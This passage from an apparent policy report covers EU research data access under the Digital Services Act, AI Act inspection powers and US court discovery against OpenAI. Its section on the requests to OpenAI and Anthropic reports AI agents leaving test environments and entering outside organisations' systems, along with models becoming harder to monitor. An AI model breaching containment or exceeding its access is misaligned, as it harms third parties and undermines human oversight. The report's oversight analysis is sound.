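Next, the researcher has to connect her project to a systemic risk. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists the recognised risks, which include negative effects on the right to non-discrimination. An advertising system that steers job ads away from women fits this category fairly easily.

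She also has to show that she needs the data. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough. Very large services have to publish a repository of the adverts they carry, so she has to explain why it can't answer her question. Suppose it doesn't show how often each advert reached men and women. She asks for those counts over three months, and for the results of the network's A/B tests, in which it shows different versions of a feature to different users. The rules specifically mention A/B tests as something researchers can request. She doesn't ask for anyone's name or profile, which makes the request easier to justify.

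Researchers can't easily request data without knowing what a company holds, so companies have to publish data catalogues. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, compares these catalogues to a restaurant menu. They don't have to be complete. Researchers can request data that a catalogue doesn't list, but they have to guess that the company holds it.

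The researcher applies through an online portal. The Belgian coordinator can make an initial assessment, but Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision because the network is established in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán accepts documents only in English or Irish. If it refuses the application, she has 14 days to ask for a review under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as amended.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the network a "reasoned request", which states what data the network must provide and how. The network can ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that providing access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that commercial concerns should normally lead to a safer form of access, and shouldn't automatically justify a refusal. The network can also propose mediation,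 but the coordinator doesn't have to take part and still makes the final decision.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the application and send the reasoned request | Coordinator | 80 working days, with extensions |
| Ask for changes | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Mediate, if both sides agree to it | Coordinator and company | Up to 40 working days |

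Van de Kerkhof calculates that these add up to as many as 150 working days, or about seven months, before any extensions. A researcher on a one-year contract could have less than half of it left when the data arrives.

A company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to challenge the request under Irish law immediately on receiving it, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The deadlines are tight. No case seems to have shown how long a court challenge would delay access.

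The company could probably send the counts in this example as a file. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where the researcher analyses the data on a computer system run by the company or a third party and doesn't receive a copy. The company shouldn't restrict which analysis software she uses. The coordinator can withdraw access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

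### The first applications

Applicants have found it hard to get access in practice. Two computer scientists and a lawyer at Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven criteria. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe what went wrong.

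The team were full-time university staff, but they failed to prove that they worked at research organisations because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. The regulator also asked for more detail on their commercial independence, data security, choice of data and time frames, and what they would publish. It seems to have accepted their funding disclosure and the link to systemic risk, since it didn't question either, so the legal purpose of the research apparently wasn't the obstacle.

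Goanta and Iamnitchi applied as they would for a research grant, but concluded that Article 40(4) is a legal procedure. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is sensible, though it favours large universities. They also admit that they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so their case is a weak guide to how later applications will do.

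Few researchers have applied. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counts 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened. In the Irish survey, 103 researchers alone had expected to submit 448 applications within six months and 602 within the first year. The survey suggests some reasons for the shortfall. Asked what might stop them from applying, 58% named funding, 47% the application process and 43% legal, personal or safety repercussions from researching the platforms.

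As of mid-September 2026, coordinators had approved no applications, according to Bruns (2026), so in its first ten months the right of access had produced no data that anyone could use for checks. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* consists of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. No approval seems to have become public since. By the date of the talk, even an application from 19 May would have passed the ordinary limit of 80 working days. The coordinators may still have followed the rules, since they can extend the deadline and, as Weller described, go through several rounds with applicants before considering approval.

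Ireland's workload may be part of the problem. Of the 448 applications that survey respondents planned for the first six months, 317 concerned companies based there. Other countries' coordinators can help with the initial assessment, but they can't approve those applications.

### The fine against X

The rules on public data have applied since 2023, so there is more evidence on how companies follow them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for restricting researchers' access to public data. Republicans on a US congressional committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision in January 2026, and Marsh and Seiling (2026) go through its reasoning in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Neither Marsh nor Seiling is a neutral observer, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit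 that X had denied data, and Seiling coordinates a project that tracks researchers' applications. However, most of what they report comes from the Commission's findings and X's documents.

For the first five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it approved 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X often asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave researchers two weeks to answer.

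X also read the phrase "systemic risk" narrowly. Suppose an American researcher wants to collect posts about elections in several countries, including some in the EU, to study foreign influence campaigns. X would have objected that she wasn't in the EU, that she was studying what users did rather than how X worked, and that her project wasn't exclusively about Europe. The Commission rejected all three arguments. Researchers can live anywhere, research on how people use a service counts, and a project can include other countries if this helps explain risks in the EU.

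The Commission also found that X has to provide this access free of charge. X had been directing rejected applicants to its paid API, where equivalent access cost at least $5,000 a month. The refusals are therefore hard to defend on privacy grounds, since X was selling the same posts to anyone who paid.

The decision's findings on scraping, which means using software to copy information from web pages, may matter most for testing AI. The Commission found that X can't use its terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data. These researchers don't need permission first. X can still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher would then have to prove that she qualifies. The Commission ordered X to produce a plan to fix these problems by mid-April 2026.

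Other companies besides X have had such problems. AliExpress, the online marketplace, avoided a decision in June 2025 by making binding commitments, some of which concern access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation to which the company can reply.

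*Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which researchers from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin said that X rejected about three quarters of applications for data access, while TikTok approved about three quarters. They added that the data platforms provide has repeatedly turned out to be incomplete and unreliable when researchers compared it with scraped data. A company's approval rate is therefore a poor measure of whether researchers get data they can use.

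Researchers who are refused public data can complain to a coordinator or the Commission, but the Commission looks for general patterns and doesn't rule on individual cases. Peers notes that EU case law hasn't clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act against a platform in court. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designation as very large platforms, which subjects them to the Act's strictest rules. Both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. A company that won such a case would no longer have to give researchers data under Article 40.

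### Privacy, trade secrets and missing catalogues

Platforms objected to the rules on non-public data while the Commission was drafting them. According to Weller, they argued that the data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. She replied that the same companies regularly sell data. Her reply is fair for public posts but less convincing for private messages or browsing histories, which a platform may never have sold.

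Some independent experts share the privacy concern. Van de Kerkhof points out that universities anywhere in the world can apply, including those in countries with weak data protection or where the government interferes in universities. An earlier draft would have required coordinators to consult a data protection authority, but the final version makes this optional. Secure environments would prevent most of the harm, because researchers never receive a copy of the data. Only 39% of the researchers in the Irish survey had access to a secure environment, so companies or third parties would have to provide many of them.

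Trade secret claims are harder to deal with because outsiders can't easily check them. If a network says that its advertising data would reveal how its ranking system works, the coordinator has to judge this without a complete inventory of what the network holds. Van de Kerkhof calls the broader problem a "data standoff", in which researchers have to specify data they can't see and companies can object in ways that are hard to verify. The catalogues should help, but Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial.

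The Act also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made, anonymised sets of numbers. Van de Kerkhof thinks it is unclear whether researchers can obtain internal policy documents, or information that a platform has inferred about its users. This could affect whether researchers can obtain an AI system's system prompt, because a company could say that the prompt is an internal instruction and not data. A regulator wouldn't have this problem, because it can demand an explanation of how the system works.

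### Counting Grok's sexualised images

Public data can be enough to show that an AI system is causing harm on a large scale. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted, and scaled up the results. The method is the same as in an opinion poll:

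estimated total = share of the sample × number of images posted

About 65% of the sample must have counted as sexualised, since 0.65 × 4.6 million is about 3 million. The 95% margin of error on that share is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

or about 30,000 images either way, which is tiny next to 3 million. The figure for children is much less certain. It corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so the margin is around 4,500 either way, or between 18,500 and 27,500 images in total.

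These margins assume that the sample was random and every label correct. Wrongly classifying one image in a thousand as showing a sexualised child would add 4,600 to the estimate. The larger figure depends even more on the definition of "sexualised", because someone has to decide whether an ordinary beach photograph counts. The estimate is strong evidence that the problem was enormous, but the exact number depends on these judgements.

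The count also doesn't show how many of the images were illegal. A picture of an adult in a bikini may be lawful if she requested it or isn't a real person. To find out, an investigator would need the user's request, the original photograph and some evidence of consent. Public posts contain only some of this, such as a request written in a reply. The count excludes images that users made privately and never posted, so the true number of images was probably higher. X holds logs that could supply most of the missing information.

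Outsiders had trouble studying non-consensual sexualisation on X even when the material was public. Marsh and Seiling report that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's attempts to get data on it. With free access to the public posts, several groups could have drawn their own samples and checked each other's labels. Without it, a group may have to pay for access or risk being blocked for scraping, so there are fewer independent estimates.

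On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service in the EU. It had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. The Commission's powers to investigate and to preserve documents are much better suited to finding out what X knew than any sample of posts. But the investigation is mainly about X's duty to manage risk, which X could breach even if many of the images were lawful.

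### ChatGPT as a search engine

Grok came under the DSA because X was already a designated platform, and the same is true of AI features in other large services. For example, AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, are part of a designated search engine. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes one of the first requests for non-public data, which concerns how much traffic the summaries take away from news sites. Several of the 49 applications that coordinators had received by May 2026 presumably concern AI too, since the Commission lists AI features among their main topics.

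A standalone chatbot is harder to fit under the Act. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes as a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing systemic risks and giving researchers access to data (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

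It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because many conversations don't involve a web search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking but not its private messages. They think there's a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too. They have argued since 2023 that the DSA should cover it, so they may be somewhat optimistic about the Act's reach. Article 40 may not apply to research on whether ChatGPT gives unlawful advice in ordinary conversations.

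The route for public data may also be less useful for a chatbot than for a social network. Posts on X are visible to everyone, while ChatGPT normally shows each answer only to the person who asked, so researchers can scrape very little apart from conversations that users have chosen to share. A researcher could argue that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible because anyone can ask the same question, and that OpenAI therefore can't forbid her from sending thousands of questions automatically through the website. Testing the website this way would be valuable because results from the API may not apply to it. But the X decision was about existing posts, and applying it to answers that a system writes on request would extend it considerably.

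A successful application for non-public data could provide information that no outside test can. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often ChatGPT's search function sends people in the EU to fraudulent online shops. Under Article 40(4), she could request a random sample of real searches and the links that ChatGPT returned, so she wouldn't have to guess what people ask. Because people reveal very personal things to chatbots, she would almost certainly have to work in a secure environment and take out only totals.

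If she examined 100,000 searches for products and found 200 that led to known fraudulent shops, the rate would be 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. Because the sample comes from usage logs, the rate would describe real use rather than a test. She could ask for a new sample after an update to see whether the rate had changed. OpenAI could object that it doesn't keep some of the data, or that the sample would expose confidential information. The coordinator would then have to decide who was right.

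### Which legal questions count as systemic risks

Researchers can use Article 40 only to study systemic risks in the EU or what companies do to reduce them. The list of systemic risks is broad and includes the spread of illegal content, harm to public health, elections and minors, and negative effects on fundamental rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and consumer protection. Many of the legal rules used in tests of AI agents would fall under one of these headings. The Commission's decision on X also supports a broad reading of Article 40, since the Commission accepts studies of users' behaviour and small, qualitative projects as well as large statistical ones.

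Researchers can use Article 40 to study whether a service regularly harms a protected group, but a person who thinks the service discriminated against her can't use it to get her own records. She isn't doing research, and her claim concerns one decision. A published study might help her show a pattern, but she would still have to prove what happened in her case, probably with evidence obtained under another law.

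Finding a risk is also different from finding that somebody broke the law. The sociologist might discover that women saw an advert for a well-paid job 30% less often than men. A court deciding whether that was unlawful discrimination would have to consider who was responsible, whether the advertiser or the network chose the audience, and whether there was a justification. Her data could help with some of this, particularly if the A/B tests showed that the network's system caused the gap. But coordinators approve access to data for research on systemic risks, so they may not accept a request for emails that show what a manager intended.

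Copies that infringe copyright are illegal content, so a researcher could use Article 40 to study how many of them an AI feature spreads on a platform. It is harder to use Article 40 to find out whether a company trained its model on a particular novel, because the copying happened before any user saw an answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that training data is relevant because it affects the quality of the information that ChatGPT provides. A researcher could also cite EU law's protection of intellectual property as a fundamental right. Either argument might work for a study of training data in general, but a novelist with a complaint about a single book would probably do better in court.

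The most important omissions concern which services are covered, rather than how risk is defined. An employer's hiring software or a city's welfare model isn't an online platform or a search engine, so Article 40 doesn't apply to it, however many people it harms. A coding agent that companies use through an API probably isn't covered either, even if its developer also runs ChatGPT. The Commission's separate power over general-purpose AI models under the AI Act doesn't depend on how many people use them to search the web.

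## The EU AI Act and the Commission's power to inspect models

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has given the European Commission the power to inspect general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude). The power applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By early December 2026 the Commission had sent written questions to more than 30 companies, but it doesn't seem to have inspected a model yet.

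### From written questions to fines

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its powers escalate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, goes through them in order:

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Yes, since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | Apparently not |
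| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Apparently not |
| 101 | Impose a fine | Apparently not |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission then receives the company's own account. For example, if a developer reported that its agent stayed within its permissions in 99.9% of tests, the Commission could ask for the test report, but it couldn't rerun the tests or try different ones without access to the model.

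Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office access and evaluate AI models after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page doesn't attach the condition about insufficient information to this second purpose. If the AI Office feared that a developer was losing control of a new model, it could therefore request access without first gathering information under Article 91.

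The AI Office can, but does not have to, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before using any of these powers. Before an evaluation, the dialogue would cover the developer's internal tests and safeguards. Before the Commission requires changes under Article 93, the developer can offer commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and take no further action.

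The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. He gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 lists those refusals under the 3% maximum too. If the maximum for refusing were lower, a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to refuse.

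### What access can include

The Act contains little detail on access beyond mentioning APIs and source code. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. To get access, the Commission issues a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. A developer therefore can't comply by opening a limited interface of its own choosing.

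The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include:

- an API, or the company's internal access
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

In principle, this access is at least as deep as AL3, the highest access level that researchers have proposed for outside evaluators. The list doesn't include training data or usage logs, but some of a developer's employees can presumably search both, so the Commission could ask for the same access. It could also request the data and logs as information under Article 91.

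The Commission can set minimum requirements for performance, response time and the volume of queries. These affect how much an evaluator can test. Suppose the AI Office wants to run 30,000 agent tasks that take ten minutes each. If the developer allows ten at a time, the tests will take

30,000 × 10 / 10 = 30,000 minutes

or about three weeks of continuous running. If it allows 200 at a time, they will take about a day. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a violation would suggest a true rate of at most about 0.01%.

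The European Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the test prompts, work out what the AI Office suspects, and train the next version to pass. Switching off logging also makes it harder for the developer to cheat selectively during the evaluation. However, evaluators who work on the developer's servers would have to trust that it had switched the logging off.

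Developers could reasonably object to inspections they cannot log. Logs help a company notice if somebody is stealing its weights or an agent is doing something dangerous during a test. They also give the company its own record if it wants to dispute the results. One compromise would be to keep security logs of who connects and how much data leaves, but not of the prompts and answers.

### Who carries out the evaluation

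AI Office staff can evaluate a model themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. It can find them through an open call and keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use an EU procurement procedure. Letting the regulator choose the evaluator improves on New York's hiring law, under which the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has done evaluations for the Commission before. It also considers any contracts the expert has had with that developer, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months. The expert has to declare any interests. A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically disqualify them under the regulation.

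A strict ban on appointing experts who have worked for developers would probably have been a mistake. Many of the people who know how to test the most capable models learned by working under contract for the developers, because few others had access. Excluding all of them would leave the Commission with few experienced evaluators. But if the Commission were too lenient, it could appoint an evaluator who hopes to win the next contract from the company under investigation. The regulation requires experts to stay independent throughout the appointment but sets no waiting period before they can work for the developer afterwards.

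Experts who evaluate models for the Commission have to keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission has to assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The developer can object to an expert in writing. The Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect business secrets, or if the developer's objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The last of these standards is hard to meet, so a company should find it difficult to disrupt an evaluation by objecting to the expert.

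### What happens to the findings

The Commission can request information and access before it opens formal proceedings against a developer. It can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market, if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but the company's own employees can't. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, generally up to a limit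 of ten years.

The regulation gives nobody else a right to see the file. If an expert finds a novelist's book in the training data, the expert can't tell her, and she can't use the regulation to get the evidence for her own lawsuit. She would have to rely on whatever the Commission publishes.

### Which legal rules the power covers

The Commission can use Article 92 to evaluate a model only for compliance with the AI Act or for systemic risk, not for compliance with the law in general.

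The Commission would have trouble using the AI Act to investigate a coding agent that uses unlicensed photographs. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. Both duties mostly concern what the developer copied to train the model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to safeguards against reproducing protected training content in their models' answers. None of these duties or commitments clearly covers a photograph that the agent finds in a folder while building a website. The Commission could therefore find the developer's copyright policy inadequate but have no basis for measuring how often the agent infringes copyright.

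Discrimination by a general-purpose model could count as a systemic risk, since the Act's definition includes negative effects on fundamental rights. But the risk must be specific to the most capable models and large in scale. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the panel's initial topics as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and "socio-technical" risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. Discrimination might fit under socio-technical risks, though it doesn't look like a priority.

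Article 92 also covers the model, but unlawful conduct often depends on a deployer's instructions. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, partly addresses this. Christoph, writing about the proposal, says it puts the AI Office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that national authorities still supervise some of these systems under the final version. The AI Office would probably supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, but not a hiring tool that another company builds on the same model.

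Independent researchers can't apply for access under Article 92. Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act propose their own projects, but the Commission's experts work on questions the Commission sets. A researcher could answer a call for experts or try to interest the scientific panel in a risk. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but the Commission still decides whether to evaluate the model.

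### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

The code of practice gives researchers another way to get access, through the developers. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories and names Meta as the most prominent developer that hadn't signed. The Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk before releasing it, in addition to running their own tests. A company doesn't need the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

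Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Researchers apply to the company, which has to publish its selection criteria. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain conditions, such as not misusing users' data.

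This commitment is useful, but it concerns systemic risks, and the company decides who gets access. When X decided who could have its public data, it rejected most applications. "Adequate" is also vague. In August 2026 the Commission asked some developers how much access they give outside evaluators, and their answers could help it decide what is adequate.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed it with 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. High standards would make evaluations more credible. But if very few organisations met them, more companies could claim they had found nobody qualified and release their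 models without an outside evaluation.

The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks whether such evaluators should see training data, logs of internal use and incident records, and when a company could delay or redact the evaluators' reports. This material would also be valuable for legal questions, although the workshop is about systemic risks. The proposal is at an early stage, and the call creates no new duties.

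### Hiring tools, welfare models and other high-risk systems

Hiring software and welfare models such as Rotterdam's come under a different part of the AI Act, the rules on high-risk systems. National market surveillance authorities, which are similar to product safety regulators, enforce most of these rules.

Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk system must give these authorities full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets. Another article lets them request the system's automatic logs, if the provider controls them. An authority could therefore demand the kind of training data that Rotterdam refused to give journalists.

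Source code is harder to get than data or documentation. Under the 2024 wording of *Article 74*, an authority can get it only if it needs the code to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The Commission's power over general-purpose models doesn't make source code a last resort in this way. The Article 74 restriction probably doesn't matter much in discrimination cases, because the datasets and a working copy of the system are usually more informative than the code.

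Equality bodies and similar authorities can also request documentation under Article 77. The Commission designed the Omnibus to send these requests through the market surveillance authority, which would get the documents from the company if it didn't already have them. This arrangement could save a small equality body from pursuing a large vendor, but the equality body would have to wait for another authority to act.

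None of these powers will be very useful for a while. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page notes. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts

The Future of Life Institute gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 74. The authorities may therefore already have the power to inspect a hiring tool, but the requirements they would check it against don't apply yet. Systems already in use when the requirements start will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2030.

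Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and report the results to the market surveillance authority. This duty starts in December 2027 too, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It mainly covers public bodies and companies that provide public services, so it would probably apply to a city like Rotterdam but not to most private employers.

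### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

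That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, relying on Euronews, that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked for further details in November.

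A person who entered those systems without permission would probably have committed a crime. The Commission's questions are mostly about how the companies manage risk. The Commission says it asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies could reveal a pattern of unlawful conduct by AI agents, but the Commission isn't investigating whether anyone broke computer crime laws.

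On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission therefore hadn't used Article 92 to evaluate either company's models, and no evaluation of another developer's model seems to have become public. In an open letter in November, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations followed the requests for information.

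The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding that the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. In early December it was still assessing the replies, so the Commission hasn't necessarily been slow. The Office could avoid this condition by citing systemic risk as its reason for the evaluation instead, and agents leaving their test environments are a fairly clear example of such a risk.

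In these cases, access would probably add a lot to the companies' written replies, which can cover only the incidents that the companies know about and choose to report. Experts with the same access as employees could search the records of other test runs for incidents that nobody had noticed.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that calls the OpenAI incident a murky area for enforcement for the same reason.

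The opposing argument is that the incidents could be a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a test that affects outside organisations is evidence of how well a company does this, including for the models it already sells. The argument would be much stronger if the company had already released the model it was testing.

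The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This describes a planned trial much better than an accident, even one in which an agent enters a real organisation's systems. For an unreleased model, the lawyers who favour the exemption seem to have the better reading of the text. The Commission could reply that this reading would defeat the purpose of the Act, because some serious risks arise before release. No court seems to have ruled on the issue.

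The outcome will affect access as well as fines. If the exemption applies, the Commission could still evaluate released models, but a developer could refuse to hand over records of earlier tests. The Commission might have no access to models that a company uses only internally.

### Staffing and expertise

The AI Office has over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Christoph calls the Office significantly underresourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also helped write the open letter calling for full enforcement.

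Forty people are enough to do a few evaluations. If one evaluation took five people three months, it would use 15 of the unit's 480 months of staff time a year, or about 3%. But the unit also has to review companies' documents, assess their replies and follow a technology that changes every few months. Its background in cybersecurity suits the OpenAI and Anthropic cases well, but would help less in working out whether a model discriminates, which takes lawyers and statisticians.

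Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and the panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the members work in academia, so they may have little experience inside a frontier developer. Christoph thinks independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models are in even shorter supply than the AI Office's own staff.

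The Digital Services Act offers a rough guide to how long enforcement might take. Its duties took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but didn't fine the company until December 2025. The same interval of about 28 months, counted from August 2026, would put the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in December 2028. Christoph notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

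## The New York Times v. OpenAI and access ordered by a court

A publisher can sue to find out whether a company trained a model on its articles, but it can't use the EU's inspection powers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the court later combined the case with those of other publishers and authors. The publishers' experts have since searched OpenAI's training data and millions of real ChatGPT conversations. Nobody seems to have obtained such deep access under the Digital Services Act or the AI Act.

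The court hasn't yet decided whether OpenAI's copying was lawful. As of 2 November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and none seems to have become public since.

### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a US civil case, before any trial, in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. A party can request documents, inspect computers, send written questions and question witnesses under oath. Requests must be proportionate to the needs of the case. If a company refuses, the other side can ask the judge for an order, and the judge can punish the company if it disobeys.

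Companies usually hand over sensitive material under a court's protective order, which limits who can see it and how they can use it. For example, a company's source code might go only to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. When lawyers quote such material in a brief, they file the full version under seal and a redacted version for the public.

In this case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides disputes about discovery. A party that disagrees with one of her orders can file an objection with District Judge Sidney Stein, who overturns the order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law.

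### Searching the training data

In February 2024 the Times asked for documents showing how OpenAI had used Times articles in training. OpenAI agreed to an inspection, but in September it told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided.

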